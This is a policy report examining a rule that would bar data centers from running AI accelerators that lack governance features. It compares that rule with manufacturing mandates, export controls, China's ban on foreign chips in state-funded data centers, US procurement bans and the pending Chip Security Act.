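# Barring AI chips without governance features from data centers

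## What would a rule on chip use add?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that specialises in the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best known. People who want to oversee AI have often focused on these chips because the largest AI systems need many thousands of them working together in data centers, and a handful of companies make nearly all the chips. Some propose that chips carry governance features, which are functions in the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs it) that let an outside party check where the chip is, confirm what it is, or limit what it does.

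A government that wants AI chips to have governance features can require factories to build them in (a manufacturing mandate) or bar data centers on its territory from running chips without them (a use rule). No country appears to have a full use rule in force as of December 2026, and the parts of the proposal are spread across longer plans for international agreements on AI. The argument for a use rule is that a manufacturing mandate binds only factories that a participating government can reach, while a use rule applies where the chips are run.

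### How a chip reaches a data center

The company that designs an accelerator usually does not manufacture it. Nvidia, for instance, sends its designs to a fabrication plant, or fab, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. A packaging plant mounts the finished silicon die beside stacks of fast memory and wires them into one component. A server maker then puts several of these components, often eight, into a machine with ordinary processors, network connections and cooling. The last party in the supply chain is the operator, the company or public body that runs the data center and is responsible for the chips in it.

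Very few companies handle the early stages of chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI agreements, points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging method that the leading accelerators use. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines for the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, with so few sites to watch, inspectors could follow every new chip from fabrication to installation, and governments could halt production at any fab they could not track. This is about the strongest argument for a manufacturing mandate.

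In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who says that after packaging, a chip may go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale gives smugglers an opening. Tavenner also cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export rules.

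### What the features are for

The simplest feature is location verification. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a version in which servers at known locations send the chip a short signal and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Light travels roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond puts the chip within about 100 kilometres. Delays in real networks increase this maximum. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but too coarse to identify the building.

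Other features limit use. CNAS describes a cap on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would stop a buyer from building a cluster large enough to train a leading model. It also describes an "offline license" that allows a chip a set amount of computing, after which the chip slows down or stops.

All of this depends on the chip being able to prove its identity. Attestation is meant to provide that proof: the chip cryptographically signs a statement about its identity and the firmware it runs, using a private key stored inside it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify that key as the main weak spot, since anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location.

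*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more ambitious design, the flexHEG. A second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that wipes the chip's keys if someone tampers with it. The processor could, for example, require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none arrives. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes devices that only report from devices that block forbidden computation. With the first kind, governments still have to punish owners who break a rule or stop reporting. A rule on chip use could require either kind, and its text would have to specify which.

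Sources disagree about how close any of this is to working. CNAS says many of the building blocks are already in chips on sale, and compares them to the mechanism that stops an iPhone from installing unauthorised applications, but it adds that commercial versions are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a pending US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

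### What a factory mandate misses

A manufacturing mandate would require governance features in every accelerator above a performance threshold. US export rules already measure chips by total processing performance, on which an Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one version of the mandate as part of a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would take effect in stages. Member states would first give each top chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry. Suppliers would then keep a record of who holds each chip. After that, the chips would need built-in security features, and in the last stage members would withhold the chips from states outside the agreement.

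Oversight could be fairly tight inside participating factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest resident inspectors, and manufacturing equipment that needs the inspectors' authorisation before it can produce a different design. They would also have testers check a random sample of finished devices. If an attacker slips *n* compromised devices into production and testers pick each device with probability *p*, the chance of picking at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testing one device in a thousand gives a 63% chance of picking at least one if 1,000 are compromised, but less than 10% if 100 are, so sampling detects large-scale cheating better than small-scale cheating. Testers cannot sample devices at a factory that inspectors cannot enter, so *p* is zero there.

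| Gap in the mandate | How chips without the features come about | What a use rule could do |
|---|---|---|
| Factories outside the scheme | A fab in a non-participating state, or a secret fab, has no supervised duty to add anything | Deny those chips a place in participating states' data centers |
| Packagers outside the scheme | A supervised fab makes the die; a plant elsewhere packages it without the security processor or enclosure | Judge the finished chip, whatever the origin of its die |
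| Altered designs | A designer orders a version that omits the features, or one that falls just under the threshold | Exclude the first version; the second still passes |
| Chips from before the mandate | They already sit in racks and warehouses | Bar them, or allow them for a time on conditions |
| States that never join | Their governments bind neither factories nor data centers | Keep their chips out of participating states; leave what they run at home untouched |

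In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor may be a separate chip, and the enclosure goes around the whole assembly. An inspector who watched only the fab could therefore see a compliant die leave for a packaging plant that adds neither. A mandate on new production would also not cover existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Aarne and Petrie hope that owners would send back "some fraction" of existing chips for retrofitting.

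A mandate on its own also rewards manufacturers that stay outside it. Security hardware costs money and brings oversight that some buyers would rather avoid. If operators in participating states can buy from anyone, a factory outside the scheme can take sales from compliant factories by offering a cheaper chip with less oversight. A rule on chip use would block those sales, but not sales within a state that stays out. Petrie and colleagues also concede that a state able to make its own chips could leave even a strict agreement by going back to making them without the features.

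### The rule in one sentence

A use rule might read:

> No operator in a participating state may install or run an accelerator above the set performance threshold, whatever its country of origin, unless it has the required governance features and those features work.

An accelerator that meets the condition is an approved chip, and one above the threshold that fails it is an unapproved chip. The duty falls on the operator, whom the state can find and fine, whereas the manufacturer may be beyond its reach. The words "install or run" make the duty a continuing one, so an operator is in breach if a chip that passed on delivery loses a working feature a year later. The rule does not forbid owning or selling an unapproved chip. It also does not address gaming hardware, some of which is fast enough to cross a plausible threshold. Aarne and Petrie think lawmakers could probably exempt consumer chips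 as long as nobody can stockpile them for use in clusters.

Aarne and Petrie come closest to this rule in the literature, but they leave the question open. They write that an international body would have to decide which clusters of chips without flexHEGs should face extra reporting and which it should prohibit, depending on policy goals and the technology available at the time. A rule on chip use would prohibit them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, leans toward reporting and monitoring instead. Governments could require owners to report any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and large data centers could keep their chips, even those with no governance features, while inspectors monitor them. Chips secure enough for remote monitoring would come after some years of research, as new products or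 as retrofits.

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the contents of eight proposed agreements, including this kind of treaty, into 34 policy categories. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, and four include on-chip verification. None of the 34 categories is a ban on running chips that lack governance features.

The case for the ban depends partly on what on-chip checks offer that physical inspection doesn't. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspection could begin at once but needs access to the building, while on-chip checks avoid that intrusion and require better chips than now exist. A use rule would push operators towards chips that are easy to check, but they would have to idle or replace the others.

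### Three places where the rule could act

Governments could apply the rule through kinds of official decisions they already make. Customs could refuse entry to unapproved chips, and importers would be responsible for false declarations. A cloud license could require companies that rent out computing power to run only approved chips, and a company that broke this condition could lose its license. A site permit or grid connection approval could set the same condition for a building. The developer who applies would be responsible at first, and the operator would take over that responsibility once the machines arrive.

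Suppose a fab in a country outside the scheme makes eight accelerators, all above the threshold. A local plant packages the chips, and a local firm assembles them into a server. Neither company has to add governance features, and the use rule does not apply to either. A distributor sells the server to a reseller in another non-participating country, and the reseller finds a buyer who runs a data center in a participating country.

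A customs officer can stop a shipment at the port if the paperwork names a chip model that is not on the approved list. A reseller may get past customs by writing only "server" on the paperwork or by sending the accelerators separately as spare parts. A rule on chip use would then require the data center operator to check the model and request an attestation from the chips before installing them. These chips could not provide a valid one, so an honest operator would return the server. An operator who installed it anyway would be breaking the rule and, unlike the reseller, would have a building and a business inside the country.

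If the operator rents the server out, the cloud regulator can compare the license holder's chip register with the machines in the data center. If the operator uses the server only for its own models, it may not need a license. The permit authority could still find the chips when it inspects the site, but only if the building is new enough for its permit to contain the condition. The chips might go undetected in an older data center with spare power. None of the three checks applies to a buyer who leaves the server abroad and rents time on it over the network, unless the rule also covers computing bought from foreign data centers.

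### How this differs from an export control

Export controls govern what leaves a country. CNAS notes that US licensing covers AI chips above certain performance levels if they contain American components or are made with American tools or software. But a shipment triggers the controls, and the exporter loses track of the chip soon afterwards. In one case CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. End-use controls consider what a chip will be used for as well as where it is going, but they are still export rules.

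The Chip Security Act, the US bill that Foster cosponsors, shows the difference because it asks for something like governance features. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, summarises the bill as requiring high-performance chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers a chip that is "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". It would not cover a chip that goes from Nvidia to a data center in Texas. Periodic audits at the customer's site would also count as a security mechanism, so the bill might not require anything inside the chip. In November 2026 the bill was a candidate for inclusion in the annual defense bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking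 Committee backed a slate of measures on chip sales to China for the same package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

A private arrangement comes closer to a use rule. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia intends to require location verification from cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date. Like a use rule, the requirement would apply to the data center. But it would cover only Nvidia's chips, so a cloud company could avoid it by using another maker's accelerators.

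## Who already bars chips from data centers?

China and the United States already restrict which AI chips some organizations may buy or run. China's rule applies to builders of state-funded data centers. The United States warns companies everywhere against using certain Chinese chips, and separately limits what federal agencies may buy. All three measures target chips based on who made them or where, and none depends on whether a chip has governance features.

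### China's ban in state-funded data centers

The Chinese ban is the closest thing to a use rule now in operation, although outsiders know of it only second-hand. Two unnamed people said in Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) that the government had issued guidance requiring new data center projects with any state funding to use only AI chips made in China. Regulators had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide case by case on projects that were further along. The guidance covered Nvidia's H20, then the best AI chip the company could legally sell to China. It also covered the faster H200 and B200, which US rules barred from sale to China but gray-market sellers supplied.

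The two sources did not name the agency behind the order, and it was unclear whether it applied in every province. FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute, calls the ban "new legislation", but Reuters' sources described it only as guidance. Regulators have not made public how they measure the 30% or how they decide whether to spare a project that is further along.

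The ban applies to data centers that receive state funding, so regulators could enforce it against private companies. According to Reuters, most data centers in China were built with some state funding, and AI data center projects have received more than $100 billion of it since 2021. Reuters' sources described only one specific project that was affected, a facility with Nvidia chips that a private technology company with state funding had planned in a northwestern province. The company put the project on hold before breaking ground.

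The ban was the last of several steps in 2025. In August, data center operators were told to buy at least half their chips from domestic makers, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. In September, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, told large internet companies to stop buying Nvidia processors, as FDD notes.

The ban's status in 2026 is less clear. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists it as in force with no revocation date, but the entry dates from the day the news broke. In June 2026, Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, reported a draft five-year plan for a national network of data centers running on 80% domestic technology. If that figure applies to chips, the plan would allow some foreign ones, making it looser than the 2025 guidance.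 Even 80% may be hard to reach. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, says the limited output of Chinese chip factories threatens the plan's 2028 timeline.

Meanwhile, Chinese buyers have kept asking for Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures and found over $3 billion in Chinese computing projects designed around restricted Nvidia processors, including some by universities and by ventures with local government backing (AsiaOne, *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects*, 2026). The same article cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that Nvidia still accounted for 34% of Chinese AI accelerator shipments in the first half of 2026. The National Supercomputing Center in Jinan was still getting Nvidia products in November 2026, according to Radio Free Asia's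 *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026).

This doesn't prove that operators are breaking the ban, which doesn't cover projects without state money and may have allowed those more than 30% complete to continue. The $3 billion also includes buildings, power systems and purchases that may never happen. But the ban has not removed foreign chips from Chinese data centers in general. Regulators who bar one kind of chip need enough of another kind to replace it, and US sanctions on chipmaking equipment have held back Chinese production. A use rule would face the same problem if approved chips were scarce when it took effect.

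### The US warning about Ascend chips

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which names three chips from the Chinese company Huawei, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It also covers any other chip above the performance levels in US export rules if the company that developed or produced it, or that company's ultimate parent, is headquartered in China or another country on a US list.

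BIS relied on an older rule, General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone from buying, storing, using, financing or servicing an item covered by US export rules if they know of a violation connected with it. It works a little like the law on stolen goods, where a buyer who knows about the theft also commits an offense.

Using an Ascend chip may break US export rules because of how the chip was made. Its designer probably used American software, or the fab used equipment derived from American technology, and in either case the US claims authority over the chip wherever it is. The designer would then have needed a US license to send its design files to the fab, and the fab would have needed another to send back the finished chips. The rules require a further license if a company on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist that includes Huawei, takes part. BIS sees a "high probability" that at least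 one of these licenses was required. If nobody obtained it, someone broke the rules in making the chip, and anyone who knows this and uses the chip breaks them again.

The guidance makes it harder for a user to claim ignorance. BIS tells anyone who intends to deal with such a chip to first confirm with the supplier that licenses exist for both the design files and the finished chip. Penalties for violations include fines, prison and the loss of export privileges. BIS promises not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to test what it can do. Inspectors under a use rule would need a similar exemption, since they would have to run unapproved chips to study them.

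Lawyers read the BIS guidance on Chinese AI chips as very broad. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* treats it as effectively a prohibition on both US and non-US persons, with none of the usual license exceptions. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concludes that any use of the chips now effectively requires a license. Lichtenbaum's *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) more cautiously describes a notice that the chips were likely developed or produced in violation of the rules.

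BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates US export controls. It then reworded the announcement to warn of the "risks" of using them, but kept the same legal theory. The change did not satisfy China's commerce ministry, which warned on 21 May 2025 that anyone who carried out the US measure or helped to do so could be liable under Chinese law. A company with business in both countries could therefore face US penalties for using an Ascend chip and Chinese penalties for refusing to use one because of BIS's warning.

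There is no well-known case of BIS punishing a company for running an Ascend chip. The BIS guidance reaches further than the Chinese ban, since it covers private operators in every country, but BIS cannot inspect a data center in Shenzhen. The two governments' rules conflict inside China, because Beijing wants state-funded data centers to run domestic chips and Washington presumes that running the best-known of those chips is illegal. A use rule would have a narrower geographic reach than the BIS guidance, because each participating state would police only the data centers within its borders, where it can send inspectors.

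### Section 5949 and federal purchases

The third ban restricts what the US government buys. Section 5949 of the annual defense act for fiscal 2023, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2022, takes effect on 23 December 2027. Inside Government Contracts' *NDAA Prohibits Government Purchase and Use of Certain Semiconductors* (2023) describes its two parts. Under Part A, federal agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include "covered" semiconductors. Part B extends the ban to products that *use* other products containing them.

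The definition of a covered semiconductor names three Chinese companies: SMIC, a contract manufacturer that makes Ascend chips for Huawei, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Commerce can add companies with ties to the governments of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or other countries of concern.

As of December 2026, agencies and contractors still appear to lack a final rule on how to comply. The FAR Council, which writes US procurement rules, published a draft in February, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), and took comments until 20 April. The draft limits Part B to critical systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons. One of its examples is a ground station that contains no covered chip but controls a drone that does.

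The draft relies on what companies say about themselves. A bidder would make a "reasonable inquiry" into where its chips come from, ask its suppliers if it doesn't know, and certify the result. It could rely on a supplier's certificate unless it had reason to doubt it. The FAR Council considered asking for a list of each product's components but decided against it because of the cost. The draft doesn't require outside audits either. The Council expects 45,900 main contractors and 229,500 subcontractors to make these inquiries, and about 5% of the main contractors to disclose a covered chip in what they offer.

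If a covered chip turns up after the contract begins, the contractor would have 72 hours to report it, although the statute allows up to 60 days. The section contains no criminal or civil penalties of its own. A contractor could still face civil liability or be found unfit for government work, but the draft shields companies that report from both. To get that protection, companies that built the product themselves must also show a serious effort to remove the chips.

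The exceptions are wide. Agencies may keep equipment they bought before the deadline and repair it with covered parts. Commercial products with no alternative source get an extra year, to December 2028, and agency heads can grant renewable waivers of up to two years. Even so, the FAR Council estimates the total cost at about $1.9 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first. Redesigning a product to remove a covered chip would cost between $150,000 and $500,000.

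The draft reaches data centers because it covers commercial IT services. A cloud company that rents computing to a federal agency would have to certify the machines behind the service, unless it had bought them before the deadline. It could still run covered chips for its other customers. Blank Rome's *FY 2023 NDAA Muddies the Water* says an earlier version of the section would also have stopped contractors from using such chips themselves, but the compromise text appeared to drop this. Lawyers argued over the point for three years, because an earlier ban on Chinese telecom equipment does reach contractors' own use. According to National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips*, the 2026 draft clarifies the point because its wording covers only what a contractor provides to the government.

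### The limits that Washington shelved

The US government also considered restricting sales of Chinese equipment for US data centers in general, but Reuters reported in February 2026 that the Trump administration had shelved the restrictions before a planned April meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping. According to Reuters, the administration also shelved a ban on China Telecom's US operations and proposed limits on routers made by TP-Link. The Standard's *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit* and Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) both relay that one report, which relies on unnamed sources.

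Commerce tightened its chip rules in November 2026 with an interim rule on remote access (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). This was another fix to its export controls, so American data centers still face no general federal rule about which accelerators they may run.

Lifting a ban on one country's equipment is an obvious concession to offer in talks with that country. A use rule might be harder to bargain away because it names no country, though governments would surely notice whose chips it kept out.

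### Origin and features

A ban based on a chip's origin cannot replace a rule about its features, or vice versa. Four chips illustrate how much the results differ. Two are hypothetical, because no accelerator on sale has all the features that a strict use rule might require.

| Chip | China's ban | BIS guidance | Section 5949 | Use rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip without the features | Barred from new state-funded projects | Not affected | Agencies may buy it | Barred |
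| Nvidia chip with the features | Barred from new state-funded projects | Not affected | Agencies may buy it | Allowed |
| SMIC-made Ascend without the features | Allowed | Use presumed illegal without a license | Agencies may not buy it from December 2027 | Barred |
| SMIC-made Ascend with the features | Allowed | Use presumed illegal without a license | Agencies may not buy it from December 2027 | Allowed |

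The Section 5949 column assumes that the Nvidia products contain no covered parts.

A rule based on a chip's origin is easier to enforce than one based on its features, because a chip's maker never changes, while its features need checking for as long as it runs. The model name of a large accelerator also usually identifies its maker. That isn't true of the millions of small chips inside ordinary electronics, which is why the FAR Council expects so many inquiries.

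A manufacturer can comply with a rule that requires governance features by adding them to its chips. Huawei cannot make an Ascend chip that satisfies Section 5949 as long as SMIC produces it, but under a rule about features it could add the required ones and sell to every participating state. This matters a great deal for an international agreement, because China would have little reason to join one that barred its chips regardless of what it did. China would also have to accept the features themselves, which its regulators treated as a threat in 2025.

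### The dispute over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, slow enough to meet US export limits. In July 2025, about two weeks after the US government told Nvidia it could resume sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the company to explain what the CAC called backdoor security risks in the chip and to hand over documents. The CAC pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry location tracking, and said US experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

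Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. In a company post in August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that the chips should not have kill switches or backdoors, because hackers would find and exploit them. He distinguished such hardware from optional software that the owner controls, like the service that finds a lost phone.

The CAC published no evidence that the H20 could track or disable anything, but in September it told the big internet companies to stop buying Nvidia processors. FDD attributes that order to concerns about the chips' vulnerability. November's ban covered the H20 among other chips.

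It is unclear how much security concerns influenced Beijing, which also wanted to build up Huawei and its other chipmakers. An alleged backdoor gave it a convenient reason to turn away a competitor. But the CAC was reacting to tracking proposals in the US Congress, before anyone had shown that the H20 had such a feature. If those proposals were enough to raise suspicion of the H20, a chip that openly included tracking would presumably fare worse.

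Nvidia reassured Beijing by denying that outsiders could control the H20. By that account, the H20 would be an unapproved chip under a rule that required remote limits on use. Reber's distinction wouldn't change this, because a regulator can't rely on a function that the owner can decline. The location checks that Nvidia now plans to require of foreign cloud companies would go beyond optional software.

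If China barred chips with governance features while participating states barred chips without them, Nvidia could make two versions. The version for China would come from the same supply chain as the approved one, and smugglers could carry it back across the border. Or Nvidia could sell one chip everywhere and turn the features on in firmware only where the law required them. But leaving the features off in China would do little to reassure Chinese regulators who suspect a hidden switch.

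## Which chips would qualify, and how could anyone tell?

If Nvidia sold one chip everywhere and turned on its governance features only where the law required them, a use rule could allow one chip and bar another of the same model. Before installing a chip, an operator would have to know whether the rule covers that type, whether the model has the required features, and whether the individual unit is genuine and its features work. Lawmakers can define which chips the rule covers by setting a numerical threshold, but the features have to be tested, and it matters a great deal who tests them.

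### Setting the threshold

US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). On 8-bit numbers it performs about 1,979 trillion, which gives the same score. Without the bit length in the formula, the chip would look twice as powerful just because it used shorter numbers. If a chip's number formats give different scores, the highest one counts. The rules ignore the higher speeds Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros.

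In October 2023 the US government set the main threshold at 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. The makers' published speeds, and outside estimates for the Huawei chip, give these approximate scores:

| Chip | Main use | TPP | Above 4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Data centers in China | 2,400 | No |
| Nvidia RTX 4090D | Gaming in China | 4,700 | No |
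| Nvidia RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,300 | Yes |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Data centers | 12,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | Data centers | 15,800 | Yes |
| Google Ironwood TPU | Google's own data centers | 36,900 | Yes |

TPP measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic. The H20 has more and faster memory than the H100, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. The H20 falls below a TPP threshold of 4,800, so a use rule set at that level would let an operator fill a data center with them.

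Chipmakers can also design chips to stay below the threshold. After the US began to require a license for sales of the RTX 4090 to China, Nvidia released the slightly slower RTX 4090D. An operator who wanted the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would need about 34,000 chips with a TPP of 4,700, plus the extra servers, cabling and electricity, which would deter some buyers. Lawmakers could set a second threshold for the total TPP in one data center. If they used the draft treaty's reporting limit of 16 H100s, a total TPP of about 253,000, the rule would cover a cluster of 54 of the 4,700-TPP chips.

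A rule would have to address gaming cards separately. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the Chip Security Act that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June for the House defense bill, exempts every chip that its maker did not design or market for data centers, however fast the chip is. That makes sense for exports, where an official has to judge a shipment before anyone has used it. It makes less sense for a rule about use, because an operator who puts gaming cards in a data center has already shown what they are for. Such a rule could cover gaming cards only when they are in server racks, perhaps with an exemption for small clusters so that university labs can keep theirs.

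An export rule affects Google's TPUs only when they cross a border, and Google runs most of them in its own buildings. A use rule would cover them wherever they run, but Google designs and operates them and would be the main source of information about them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracks where its TPUs are to guard against theft. So Google may have built part of what a regulator would want, but the regulator would still need to test it independently and get the results without relying on Google to pass them on.

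### Approving a model

A laboratory could test each chip model once and add it to a public list of approved models. The maker would hand over design documents, firmware and sample chips. The laboratory would then check that each sample proves its identity, rejects unauthorised firmware and keeps its private key secret under attack.

The United States and Canada already do something similar for encryption products. Accredited private laboratories test products against a standard called FIPS 140, and the two governments publish a list of those that pass. Each entry names exact hardware and firmware versions, and US agencies that encrypt sensitive data must choose from the list. Makers have sometimes waited more than a year for a certificate. A wait that long would be a serious problem for AI chips, since Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year.

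An approved list should also specify firmware versions. The same chip can run firmware with or without support for location checks, and an update can remove a feature or introduce a security flaw. If researchers found a flaw, the regulator would take that version off the list and give operators a deadline to install a newer one.

The laboratory also has to decide how much resistance to tampering is enough. Huizenga's June version sensibly would have the Commerce Department estimate what it would cost to defeat each security method "at-scale". If an attacker must spend $50,000 per chip, which is more than an H100 costs, few buyers would bother. But if the attacker can spend $5 million once and then alter any number of chips with software, the cost for a stock of 100,000 chips is $50 each. A laboratory that reported only whether someone had defeated a single sample would miss this difference.

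### Checking a single chip

A model's place on the list proves nothing about the unit in a rack. Anyone can print a serial number on a casing, and an owner may have altered a genuine chip after buying it. Attestation deals with much of this. In a typical design it would work as follows:

1. At the factory, the chip generates two linked keys. The private key never leaves the chip. The maker signs a certificate that ties the public key to the chip's model and serial number.
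2. The maker sends the certificate to a register. When an operator buys the chip, the operator adds its own name and the address of the data center.
3. To check the chip, the regulator's server sends it a new random number, called a challenge.
4. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware, which would change if anyone altered the code. It signs the fingerprint and the random number together with its private key.
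5. The server uses the public key to confirm the signature. It then compares the fingerprint with the list of approved firmware, and the serial number with the register.

Only a device that holds the private key can produce the signature. Because the random number is new each time, an earlier reply can't be recorded and reused. If replies signed with the same key come from two data centers, someone has copied the key, and the register will show which chip to look for.

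Much of this already exists. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, Nvidia sells attestation as part of "confidential computing", which lets a cloud customer check a machine before sending it sensitive data, and the big cloud companies use it. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, James Petrie, one of the flexHEG designers, cites Nvidia's documentation as evidence that its processors already contain the key that location checks would need. A cloud company that wants to reassure its customers has little reason to attack its own machines, but under a use rule, the people with physical access to the chip might be the ones trying to fool the check.

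Chips that no one has tampered with will fail checks too. If one in a thousand fails each week because of a dropped connection or a faulty board, a data center with 100,000 of these chips will have 100 failures a week. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, would require reports to BIS when a check fails, taking into account "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. A use rule would need a similar grace period, short enough that an operator could not exploit it to run altered chips.

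Attestation also can't detect chips that never reply. An operator with 1,000 approved chips and 200 unapproved ones can return 1,000 valid signatures. An inspector has to search the building to find the other 200.

### Chips from makers outside the scheme

If participating states published the technical standard, a maker outside the scheme could design a chip that qualifies. But the factory's certificate amounts to the maker's promise that the key belongs to a chip of the stated design and that nobody kept a copy of the key. A maker that wanted to help its customers cheat could certify keys for chips with no working governance features, and those chips would pass every check.

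Someone other than the maker would therefore have to vouch for the keys. If the maker's government let them in, international inspectors could watch the factory create and register the keys. Otherwise, when the chips arrive, a laboratory in a participating state could take a random sample apart to confirm the design, have every chip generate a new key, and sign the certificates itself. This would remove the need to trust the maker about the keys, but the laboratory would still have to look for hidden weaknesses in a design it did not make, and repeat part of the work whenever the maker changed the firmware.

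Huizenga's version is more restrictive about who can be trusted. A company can comply by regularly stating that it can account for all its chips, but only if it is headquartered in the United States, belongs to a US company, or satisfies the Commerce Department that it is reliable. China would be very unlikely to join an international rule on those terms. The US government wouldn't accept keys based only on Huawei's assurances, and the dispute over the H20 has already shown that the Chinese government doesn't trust Nvidia's. An international rule would probably need a testing body in which both governments had a say.

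### The Chip Security Act's definition

The Chip Security Act comes closest to legally defining a governance feature, and its definition has become more specific over time. The 2025 text, posted by the House Select Committee on China, covered any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism and gave no examples. A later draft on the House Rules Committee's site added on-site audits and company certifications. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

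Like the committee's text, the June version accepts audits among its four ways to comply:

| Accepted mechanism | What the chip itself must do | Enough for a use rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular audits or inventories at the customer's site | Nothing | No |
| Regular statements from a trusted company that it still controls the chips | Nothing | No |
| Timed signals from a server at a known place | Send a reply that proves its identity | Yes, if the rule requires only identity and rough location |
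| Other methods that the Commerce Department accepts | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |

The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but they are unrelated to the signed replies from a chip. A use rule that adopted the bill's definition would have to drop the audits and company statements. Otherwise it would exclude almost no chips, since an ordinary H100 would comply if an auditor inspected it often enough.

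The deadlines are long. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require basic mechanisms, and the committee's text gives it a year, as Rehman points out. The Department would then have until two years after enactment to study stronger mechanisms, and another two years in which it "may" (originally "shall") require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms might arrive in December 2027 and stronger ones in late 2030, if at all.

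Huizenga's June version is weaker in places. The committee's text requires companies to report failed checks, while the June version lets the Commerce Department decide whether they must. The Department could also waive the requirements if they hurt US companies and foreign chips without the required features were plentiful. The June version doesn't direct the Department to require a kill switch or a location check that needs new hardware. Companies that only manufacture chips for others would have no duties.

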